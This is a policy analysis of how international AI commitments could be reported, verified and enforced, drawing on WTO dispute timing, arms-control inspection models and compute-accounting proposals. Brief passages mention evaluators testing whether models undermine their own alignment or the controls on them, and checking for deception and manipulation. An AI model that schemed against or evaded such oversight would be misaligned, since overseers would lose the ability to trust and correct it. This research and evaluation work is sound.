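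This account fits the poorest members' missing notifications well, as it does the argument over India's rice support, in which two governments read the same formula differently. It is less convincing when a large economy loses a case, gets a deadline and still keeps its measure. Spilker points out that a ruling removes the ambiguity, so under this account a government with enough capacity would then comply quickly. If governments comply only when defiance would leave them worse off, they would delay as long as they could.

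Spilker also suggests that governments choose complicated measures partly because such measures take longer to undo, so a delay that looks innocent may have been intended.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that good compliance does not show that enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district without cuts. The players in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that the orchestras with less rehearsal time are playing easier pieces.

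Governments also choose what to commit to. They may comply with most treaties because most require little more than governments would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues call the size of the change a treaty requires its "depth of cooperation" and argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

In the paper's example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff if they had no agreement. Each gains if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain even more by cheating while the other kept its word. As the promised cut grows, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of suspending the treaty for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even the threat of ending it forever cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. The exact numbers depend on an invented economy and a 5% interest rate, but the pattern would hold wherever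 the temptation to cheat grows faster than the shared benefit.

The evidence comes mainly from arms control and trade. The 1979 SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, close to what both sides were already planning. In trade, governments made deeper commitments in 1995 and agreed to automatic dispute panels and retaliation at the same time.

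Downs and colleagues find it harder to explain the nuclear and conventional arms treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s, which required deep cuts with little formal enforcement. They reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the cuts may have been less of a sacrifice than they seemed. That may be right, but almost any deep treaty that survives without enforcement could be explained away like this. Chayes and Chayes, on the other side, have a similar problem, since they say their starting assumption cannot be proved or disproved and defend it as useful.

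The collapse of the WTO's appeal court is a partial test. If Downs and colleagues are right, weaker enforcement should lead to more violations or more modest promises. Import restrictions now cover a record share of world trade, which is consistent with their view, but the largest increases came from the United States, for reasons that go well beyond the court.

Early compliance figures for AI commitments could be misleading. A government that promises to make its developers publish safety rules they already publish will have a perfect record. A cap on computing power below what its leading developers plan to use would be a deep commitment, but governments might disagree in good faith about what the cap covered, such as whether computing power used to refine a finished model counts towards the original training run.

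### How long a breach costs nothing

A small model shows why the timing of retaliation matters as much as its size. Suppose a breach earns the government responsible b a month. Retaliation costs that government r a month, but can begin only T months after the complaint, and nobody can charge for the time before. If another government complains on the first day and the breach lasts D months, the result is:

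Net gain = b × D, if D is no more than T

Net gain = b × D − r × (D − T), if D is more than T

The first line does not contain r, so a government that ends its breach by month T keeps the entire benefit, however severe the retaliation would have been.

By the WTO's nominal timetable, T is about 25 months: two for consultations, 12 for the panel and appeal, and about 11 to comply. If the breach earns US$10 million a month and retaliation would cost US$15 million, the model gives these results:

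| Length of breach | Benefit | Cost of retaliation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | US$30 million | 0 | US$30 million |
| 25 months | US$250 million | 0 | US$250 million |
| 40 months | US$400 million | US$225 million | US$175 million |
| 75 months | US$750 million | US$750 million | 0 |

In the model, a government does best by ending its breach in month 25, and it loses overall only if the breach lasts more than six years. In practice, the period before retaliation is longer, because nearly every stage of a dispute overruns. The dispute over meat labels fits the model rather well, since Congress acted only after arbitrators had set the amount of retaliation the United States would face for keeping the rule.

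If r is smaller than b, the government never has a reason to stop. This can easily happen at the WTO, where retaliation must match the harm to the country that won the dispute. Downs and colleagues argue that, to deter violations, a punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violation benefited it, regardless of the harm to the victim. The retaliation Antigua was allowed, for example, had little to do with what the online gambling restrictions were worth to the United States. Vidigal would reply that WTO retaliation is a temporary last resort, meant to induce compliance rather than to punish.

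The model predicts more cheating than there is. Most governments don't impose an illegal tariff for two years and then withdraw it just in time to avoid retaliation, because they need the same trading partners for other things. Chayes and Chayes would add that officials usually follow a rule without weighing whether to comply. They also argue that an action does a state more harm if it has explicitly promised not to take it. If the Soviet Union had built a large missile defence system without a treaty against one, the United States would have answered with a limited military or political move. Building one in breach of the 1972 treaty on such systems would have damaged the whole relationship.

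Suppose an agreement bans training runs above a certain size, and a government secretly allows one that takes three months. Even if its rival complained on the first day, retaliation under the WTO timetable could not begin until 22 months after the run ended. Consultations alone would take two of the three months.

Under WTO rules, retaliation must stop when the breach stops, so it would never begin against a government that had already ended a prohibited training run. A government that removes a tariff loses the tariff's future benefit, but one that ends a training run still has the model. An arbitrator could order it to delete the model, but copies are easy to hide. The gain is therefore a lump sum, V, that lasts long after the breach, and the procedure imposes no penalty.

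**Detection.** A rival may not notice the breach at once. If it has a chance q of noticing in any month, it will take 1/q months on average to notice. For a continuing breach, such as an illegal subsidy, this lengthens the free period from 25 months to 27 if q is 50%, and to 35 if q is 10%.

The rival's chance of noticing the training run before it ends is 1 − (1 − q)³. This is 87.5% if q is 50% and about 27% if q is 10%. But better detection would make no difference under the WTO's timetable, because the run would go unpunished even if the rival were certain to notice it on the first day.

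Detection matters if the parties can act within the three months or penalise a breach after it has ended. If they need one month to stop a run after noticing it, they have to notice it within the first two months. The chance of that is 75% or 19%, depending on q.

A penalty for finished breaches has to be large enough to make up for the breaches that nobody detects. If P is the penalty, p is the chance of detection and V is the model's value to the government that trained it, the run is a bad bet only when P exceeds V/p. Suppose V is US$10 billion and the government's rival can notice the run only while it is under way. The penalty would then have to exceed US$11.4 billion with the better detection rate, and about US$37 billion with the worse one.

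Nobody could force a major power to pay such a sum. The more realistic punishment is the one in Downs and colleagues' tariff example, where the other side also stops keeping the agreement. That might deter a government that values the agreement, but it also ends the restraint that the injured side wanted, and it may come too late if the secret model has already given its owner a lead.

### When inspection exposes the inspected side

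Although faster detection helps a great deal, rival powers usually refuse to open their facilities to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspection revealing enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an enemy.

In one model, a state may secretly arm, and a rival offers it a better settlement for not arming. The rival withdraws the offer if it discovers cheating. Everyone notices if the secret effort succeeds, and the rival may also detect it before then.

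Suppose the effort has a 20% chance of success in a given period, and the rival has a 50% chance of spotting an unsuccessful one. The rival then finds out 60% of the time (the 20% of efforts that succeed plus half of the remaining 80%). If the agreement is worth 10 to the cheater, it expects to lose 6. Success would be worth 40 more to it than being caught, and the attempt lowers its payoff by 1, so its expected gain is 20% of 40, minus 1, or 7. The gain exceeds the loss, so it cheats. If the rival's chance of spotting an unsuccessful effort rises above 62.5%, the expected loss exceeds 7 and the agreement holds.

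Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It rises with the value of cheating, so a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, where a single hidden weapon would matter far more. Likewise, a high cap on computing power would be easier to monitor than a total ban on some kind of training. The model may be a little optimistic for AI, because a state that succeeded in building a new system could keep it secret.

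Inspectors may learn where a country's bases are weak, which officials might defect, or what other weapons it has. The more they learn, the more the inspecting side gains by attacking or by breaking the agreement. Inspection must not reveal enough to make either worthwhile, a condition Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement. An agreement also needs enough inspection to detect cheating, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements. If inspection had no side effects, a state that meant to comply could let inspectors go anywhere, and an agreement would always be possible.

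Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The resulting uncertainty contributed to the 2003 invasion.

Between the world wars, France would not accept comprehensive arms limits without inspections, while Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. According to Coe and Vaynman, governments managed to limit battleships because they could check the numbers through ordinary espionage. Downs and colleagues give a less favourable account of the naval treaty that set those limits. They report that a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%, that two American aircraft carriers were also too heavy, and that the United States failed to detect most Japanese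 violations. Spies could probably count battleships well enough but could not weigh them. An agreement on AI chips might have a similar weakness if satellites could find the data centres but not count the chips inside.

Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that agreements between adversaries depend on domestic politics as well as the trade-off. New leaders or unrest create uncertainty about what a rival will do. Governments that had relied on informal understandings may then move towards a lightly monitored agreement, and those that had expected deception may move towards an intrusively monitored one.

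### Which side AI falls on

The trade-off is mild when inspectors can check a few large sites that contain no other secrets. It is severe when the activity is small, quick or hard to tell from civilian work, or takes place at military sites. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for a state that controls its press and runs the relevant facilities through its armed forces than for one with a free press and civilian owners.

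In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) applied similar reasoning to 24 military technologies. They asked how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. Wide use matters because an inspector checking a widely used technology sees many things unrelated to the agreement.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
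|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with no inspections, or restricted ones |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspections | Cyber weapons and drones: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" because they expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, and governments to refuse access to the code that would show the difference. They suggest governments try to restrict how others use such technology instead of whether they have it. Under such limits, a government could respond only after the damage was done, as already happens in the WTO.

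Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful, but about a narrower set of rules, those on training that needs thousands of specialised chips. He compares the obstacles to monitoring such rules with those that nuclear inspectors overcame. Nearly all countries have declared where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the two superpowers told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. The strongest monitoring system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, although weaker early ones did. Before 1991, for example, inspectors who concentrated on declared sites missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

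Baker's optimism depends on engineers developing ways to check chips without exposing the data on them, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly in a crisis. He also accepts that states may be less willing to pay for inspections of AI than of nuclear weapons.

The two positions are compatible if inspectors only need to look at the hardware. Declaring the location of a large data centre reveals little, because satellites can usually find it anyway and most American data centres belong to private companies. An inspector who counts chips may therefore pose only a modest risk. An inspector who examines the model poses a much greater risk to its owner. A Soviet inspector who measured an American missile could not take it away, but an AI model is a file, and a rival with enough access might copy it.

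A rule on training runs would be moderately hard to monitor, since inspectors need to know how much computing a data centre has done but not necessarily what it produced. Whether they can learn one without the other is largely a technical question. Commitments to test models for dangerous abilities are probably the hardest to monitor, because an outsider can hardly check a test without access to the model or to sensitive results.

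### Six conditions

These theories suggest when governments can rely on reports, complaints and limited retaliation instead of inspectors. An ordinary tariff between large trading partners meets all of the following conditions, and anyone can test a proposed AI commitment against them:

1. Breaches are visible. Outsiders can detect one from public or commercial evidence while there is still time to act.
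2. A breach harms someone who complains. The victim notices the loss, knows its cause, and has a government willing to take up the case.
3. Others can measure the harm. Two independent estimates come close enough for an arbitrator to set a penalty.
4. Breaches are reversible. A government that stops after losing a case does not keep most of what it gained.
5. The parties meet repeatedly. Each expects to need the other's cooperation again, and would lose more if the agreement ended than it could gain by one breach.
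6. Disclosure is safe. The information that proves compliance would not help a rival to attack the country or copy its technology.

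## Early observations: how AI commitments have been reported and checked

Companies and governments began making formal promises about the safety of the most advanced AI systems only in 2023. Most have no legal force, and they differ considerably in what the parties must report.

| Commitment | Who made it | Legally binding? | What they should report |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments (2023) | 16 AI companies | No | Their systems' abilities, limits and safety tests |
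| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul (2024) | AI developers from several countries | No | A public safety framework |
| Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | The G7 governments, for developers to follow | No | Answers to a questionnaire, if the developer chooses to send them |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Governments | Yes, for those that ratify it | A report within two years of joining, then at intervals |
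| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (2026) | Nine governments and about ten companies | No | Non-sensitive test results, with no date |
| WTO agreement on product standards (1995) | All WTO members | Yes | Draft rules on AI products that may significantly affect trade |

### Scoring the companies

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test new systems for dangerous abilities and to protect their model weights, the numbers a system learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the system. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

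Academics did the checking instead. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

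The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple did worst, meeting four. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that cannot be right. No company scored more than two-thirds, so with eleven zeros the average could not exceed 20.8%.) Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

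Companies scored highest on watermarking, which helps people recognise AI-generated images and sound. The average was 92%, but half of the companies made no systems that generate images or sound, and most of those got full marks automatically. These automatic scores are similar to "nil" subsidy notifications at the WTO, since a company can meet an obligation that doesn't affect it without doing anything.

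The scores measure published evidence. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets a zero, even though it may have good reasons for secrecy. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof, so the average of 53% is closer to a submission rate than to a compliance rate. The method can also be too generous, because a company got credit for a helpful step even if its other actions undermined that step. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

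The study also cannot establish that the promises changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Both groups had more than a year to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. That would fit Downs and colleagues' argument that parties mostly promise what they would have done anyway.

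The second set of promises came from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. Each promised to publish a framework explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a system if it could not keep the risks below that level.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one. The graders, who work for the nonprofit SaferAI, took their criteria from industries with long experience of managing danger, such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of each of its competitors would have scored 54%.

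They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also find that the commitments are often worded too vaguely to tell whether a company has kept them, which is a more serious problem for monitoring.

Anthropic scored 80% in the first study and 34% in the second because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had done what they promised, while Stelling and colleagues judged how good the companies' plans were. A company could fully follow a framework that scored 8%. An AI agreement that checked only whether companies had published frameworks would record that company as fully compliant.

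### Reports to the OECD

The G7's Hiroshima process, started in 2023, comes closest to a WTO-style system of regular reports from companies. It produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. On 7 February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire based on the code, with a first deadline of 15 April. The questionnaire covers how a developer assesses and manages risks, how it reports incidents, and what information it shares.

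Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that had committed to take part. Seven are Japanese, including Fujitsu, NTT and SoftBank, and six are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The OECD first published 19 reports, according to its *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and the first round eventually produced 25. Some of these came from consultancies, research bodies and educational institutions, which don't face the same risks as the companies that build the largest models.

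No one can calculate a submission rate from these numbers, whereas the WTO can calculate one for subsidy reports because it knows which governments must submit them. Companies did not sign the Hiroshima code individually, so none is required to report, and the 25 reports could come from most of the relevant developers or a small share of them.

The OECD publishes the answers in full under each organisation's name. Its analysis of the first round found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate their systems, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). That finding is based on the organisations' own accounts. The OECD also warns that taking part does not mean an organisation complies with any other framework.

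In June 2026 the OECD introduced a revised questionnaire and invited organisations to update their reports every year. According to the OECD (2026), the next analysis would include organisations that reported by 1 September. As with the WTO's periodic notifications, later reports may be harder to get than first ones, since a company gets most of the good publicity from its first report.

### Evaluators inside the companies

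The accuracy of a questionnaire depends on the honesty of the company that fills it in. In autumn 2026, two leading developers went further and let outside evaluators work on their premises.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information on compute and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see the private material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. It also works with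 SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

The reviews METR published on 20 October and 5 November were written under different terms. For the first, Anthropic could veto publication and redact anything, but it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. However, they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight.

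The November assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR saw a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other non-public data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether the findings depended on the missing parts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

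Anthropic probably redacted more in November because METR had seen more, which is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe in arms control. METR does not compete with Anthropic, but inspectors from a rival government would, and Anthropic would be most reluctant to show them the facts it removed to avoid helping other developers.

The arrangement still led to a public disagreement with the company, which self-reporting rarely does. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders have to trust METR on this to some extent because they cannot see all the evidence.

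OpenAI followed on 16 November with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. They publish independently, but under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The rules also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

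Two of the assessors have described their work:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, during training, testing and use inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.
- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

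An evaluator's right to explain the limits of its review is important. If it cannot say that it was refused a document, readers may mistake a narrow review for a thorough one.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, although he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this.

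OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the Accord's signatories agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026) considers OpenAI's claim plausible in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The programme may therefore satisfy the Accord and still fall short of what Altman promised on 12 September. A company with several overlapping promises can point to the one that is easiest to keep, and none of these promises provides for a body to decide which one counts.

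These are pilots, and most of the assessors had only just started work by early December 2026. It's too early to know how either company would react to a damaging finding, or whether it would renew the arrangement afterwards.

### What governments have promised

Governments' promises about AI have mostly been less specific than companies'. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Governments that ratify it must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

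The convention's reporting requirement is the closest equivalent in AI to the WTO's periodic notifications. Each party must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the convention to public authorities and private companies. Each party must also have its own oversight body. The conference can help settle disagreements, but there is no tribunal, and the governments concerned choose how to resolve them. Because governments have up to two years to submit their first report, there is hardly any reporting record to judge.

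The convention is also a poor guide to what AI powers would accept. The United States signed it in September 2024, but a country has no duty to report until it ratifies. China did not take part. Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. The WTO's security exception, as panels have read it, is narrower.

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is to summarise research on the risks and benefits of AI every year, and governments can discuss it at the dialogue, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI. Their work is more like the collection of better information that Wolfe credits with helping the fisheries talks than like a trade policy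 review, because neither examines an individual country's conduct.

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government committed to report on its systems or let the other check them. Compliance would be hard to verify in any case, because the relevant software is among the most secret in either country.

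The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, contains commitments from both governments and companies. Several would be useful in a monitoring system. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a shared public repository. Developers commit to having ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to giving whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns.

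The wording gives signatories a lot of discretion. Developers will support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with their existing arrangements. Signatories recognise the value of sharing information about incidents and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration sets no deadlines or common risk limits. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, the French group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

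The Paris Call's clause on testing might require little, as a recent dispute shows. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute in September 2026. Some people in Britain feared that only Washington would review advanced AI. Two months later, both the British government and Anthropic endorsed the Paris Call. Anthropic could probably decline again without breaking it, since the text does not say who decides when testing is appropriate.

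Governments have published slightly different versions of the Paris Call. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the same sentence without "verification". The Canadian version lists six governments and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. The declaration was still open to new signatories, which probably explains the extra governments. Such small discrepancies would cause trouble in a treaty. The WTO avoids them by keeping official texts and a central registry of each member's obligations.

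LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that agreed in early December to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting called by King Charles III. Counting the White House Accord and the Paris Call, Anthropic has joined three sets of commitments in about three months.

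### AI rules at the WTO

The WTO has no agreement on AI, but some of its existing rules apply to AI. For example, governments must notify the WTO of draft product standards, including those for AI products, unless the draft follows an international standard. In an emergency, a government can notify the WTO after adopting the standard.

The EU notified its draft AI Act in this way in November 2021, more than two years before it adopted the law. Other governments had time to comment, but the text changed a great deal afterwards. The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold. Legislators added the provisions on general-purpose models after the 2021 draft, so a government that studied only the notified text would have missed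 the part of the Act that most resembles an agreement on compute.

The developer's declaration to the Commission is binding and concerns an actual training run. The WTO agreement entitles other members to see the rule that requires the declaration, but not the declaration itself.

It is hard to say how many AI rules WTO members have notified. Members list the products a rule covers on the notification form, and AI has no customs code of its own. The total also depends heavily on whether the count includes only general AI laws or also rules on cars, medical devices and toys that contain AI software. Many AI systems reach customers as online services, and members notify so few of their services rules that a count based on those notices would miss many of them.

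Members can challenge AI rules through specific trade concerns, as they did with China's technology rules for banks in 2015. Most concerns about digital products come up in the product standards committee, with far fewer in other WTO bodies. The committee's job, however, is to prevent unnecessary obstacles to trade. Safety and national security are legitimate reasons for a rule, but the governments that complain usually represent exporters who find the rule too strict. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) similarly focuses on how AI and trade can support inclusive growth.

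The pressure therefore falls mostly on governments that regulate. The EU had to notify its AI Act and defend it to its trading partners. A government that lets its developers release untested systems has no draft rule to notify, and other members have no grounds to complain in the product standards committee that it lacks one.

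## Design studies: how compute and safety rules could be verified and judged

No government can yet check what another tells it about AI chips or models. Researchers have proposed ways to do this, almost none of which have been put into practice, and disagree about who should decide when a check fails.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into questions that an inspector would have to answer. These are whether the operator trained the model as declared, whether the reported test results are real, whether the declared jobs account for all the computing that a known data centre could have done, and whether anyone has a hidden data centre. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which excludes smaller developers.

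### Checking a declaration about compute

| Method | What it can establish | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Registry built from sales and factory records | Who received how many chips | Usable now for new chips, patchy for old ones |
| Inspectors, seals and cameras | Declared chips are on site and stay there | Usable now, if the host lets inspectors in |
| Chips that prove their location | Roughly where a chip is, without a visit | Needs chips that resist tampering |
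| Power and network measurements | How much a site is computing, and whether its chips work together | Sensors exist, reliable interpretation does not |
| Partial re-runs | A declared job was what the operator said | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any kind of breach, including hidden sites | Usable now, with unknown success |

The most detailed plan for a registry is in a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on AI that would surpass people at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require each government to make its companies report any group of more than 16 H100 chips (16 cost about US$500,000 in 2025). Officials would compare the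 reports with distributors' sales records and interview technicians who build data centres. Monitors would follow each new chip from the factory through packaging and testing to installation. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Any registry would have the most trouble accounting for old chips. Of the 4.5 million leading chips that Epoch AI could not trace to an owning company, it attributed 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller firms and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect more work to reduce the untraced total to about a million. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since such a cluster would have to be built from untraced chips.

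Inspectors could start work at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes visits in which inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does similar monitoring on a large scale, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities.

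Chips that prove where they are could replace some of these visits. Servers in several countries would send a chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. The owner would reveal only a general location. But the chip would have to sign each reply with a secret key stored inside it, and Scher and Thiergart think current chips protect such keys too poorly to stop a government that wants to fake a reply.

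Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. Power meters put an upper limit on how much computing a site could have done, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably tell one kind of work from another by power use alone if the operator were trying to mislead them. Network traffic is more informative because thousands of chips must constantly exchange data to train a large model, while chips answering users' questions with a finished model exchange much less.

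Governments could use that difference by slowing the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips while leaving the connections inside each group fast. The operator could still serve its customers but could not train a large model efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only small changes to existing equipment and no access to the company's code. The approach works as long as training needs far more communication than use does, as it did with 2025 methods.

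In the method closest to an audit, the operator logs every job, and inspectors rerun parts of selected jobs on machines that both sides trust and compare the results. They then add up the computing used by the confirmed jobs and check whether enough is left unexplained for a violation.

Suppose a site has 20,000 H100 chips and inspectors look at a 90-day period, or 43.2 million chip-hours. They confirm jobs that used 90% of this. Scher and colleagues' estimates imply that a well-run H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so the remaining 4.3 million chip-hours could have performed about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The inspectors can rule out a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations at the site, but not one of 10²⁵.

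Better accounting would help, but less as data centres get larger. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing and have the logs audited. They think the basic version is too weak to withstand companies that want to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. At 6%, the site in the example would have 9.3 × 10²⁴ operations unexplained, just under a limit of 10²⁵. A site five times as large would have 4.7 × 10²⁵ unexplained, well over the limit, because the same percentage error would apply to more computing.

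All the technical methods need a lead to start from, and people can supply one. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage among their six layers of verification, alongside security features in chips, devices that read network traffic and sensors such as power meters. The methods that rely on people are simple and have precedents, but nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Espionage has a further drawback if a case goes before judges, because a government may be unwilling to show them how it learned of the violation.

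Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the approaches they examined need years of research before anyone could use them. They are still optimistic, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, if a government lets foreign inspectors stand next to its machines, the chips do not need to be tamper-proof.

That condition is hard to meet because rivals usually refuse access for the reason Coe and Vaynman give, that inspectors may learn things useful to an enemy. The methods available today are intrusive, and the devices that would make inspection less intrusive do not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one such device, a secure processor attached to existing chips, in under two years. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on chip security and expected it to take another two to five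 years.

### The compute threshold

An agreement also has to say which training runs a government must report. Most proposals use a compute threshold, as the EU does when it requires developers to declare models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

New figures from Anthropic make it much harder to choose a threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders' estimates of training compute had usually been too high.

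Four days earlier David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected to a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ operations because it was about 100 times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. That would put the leading models at around 10²⁷ operations, at least ten times as many as most of the year's Claude models.

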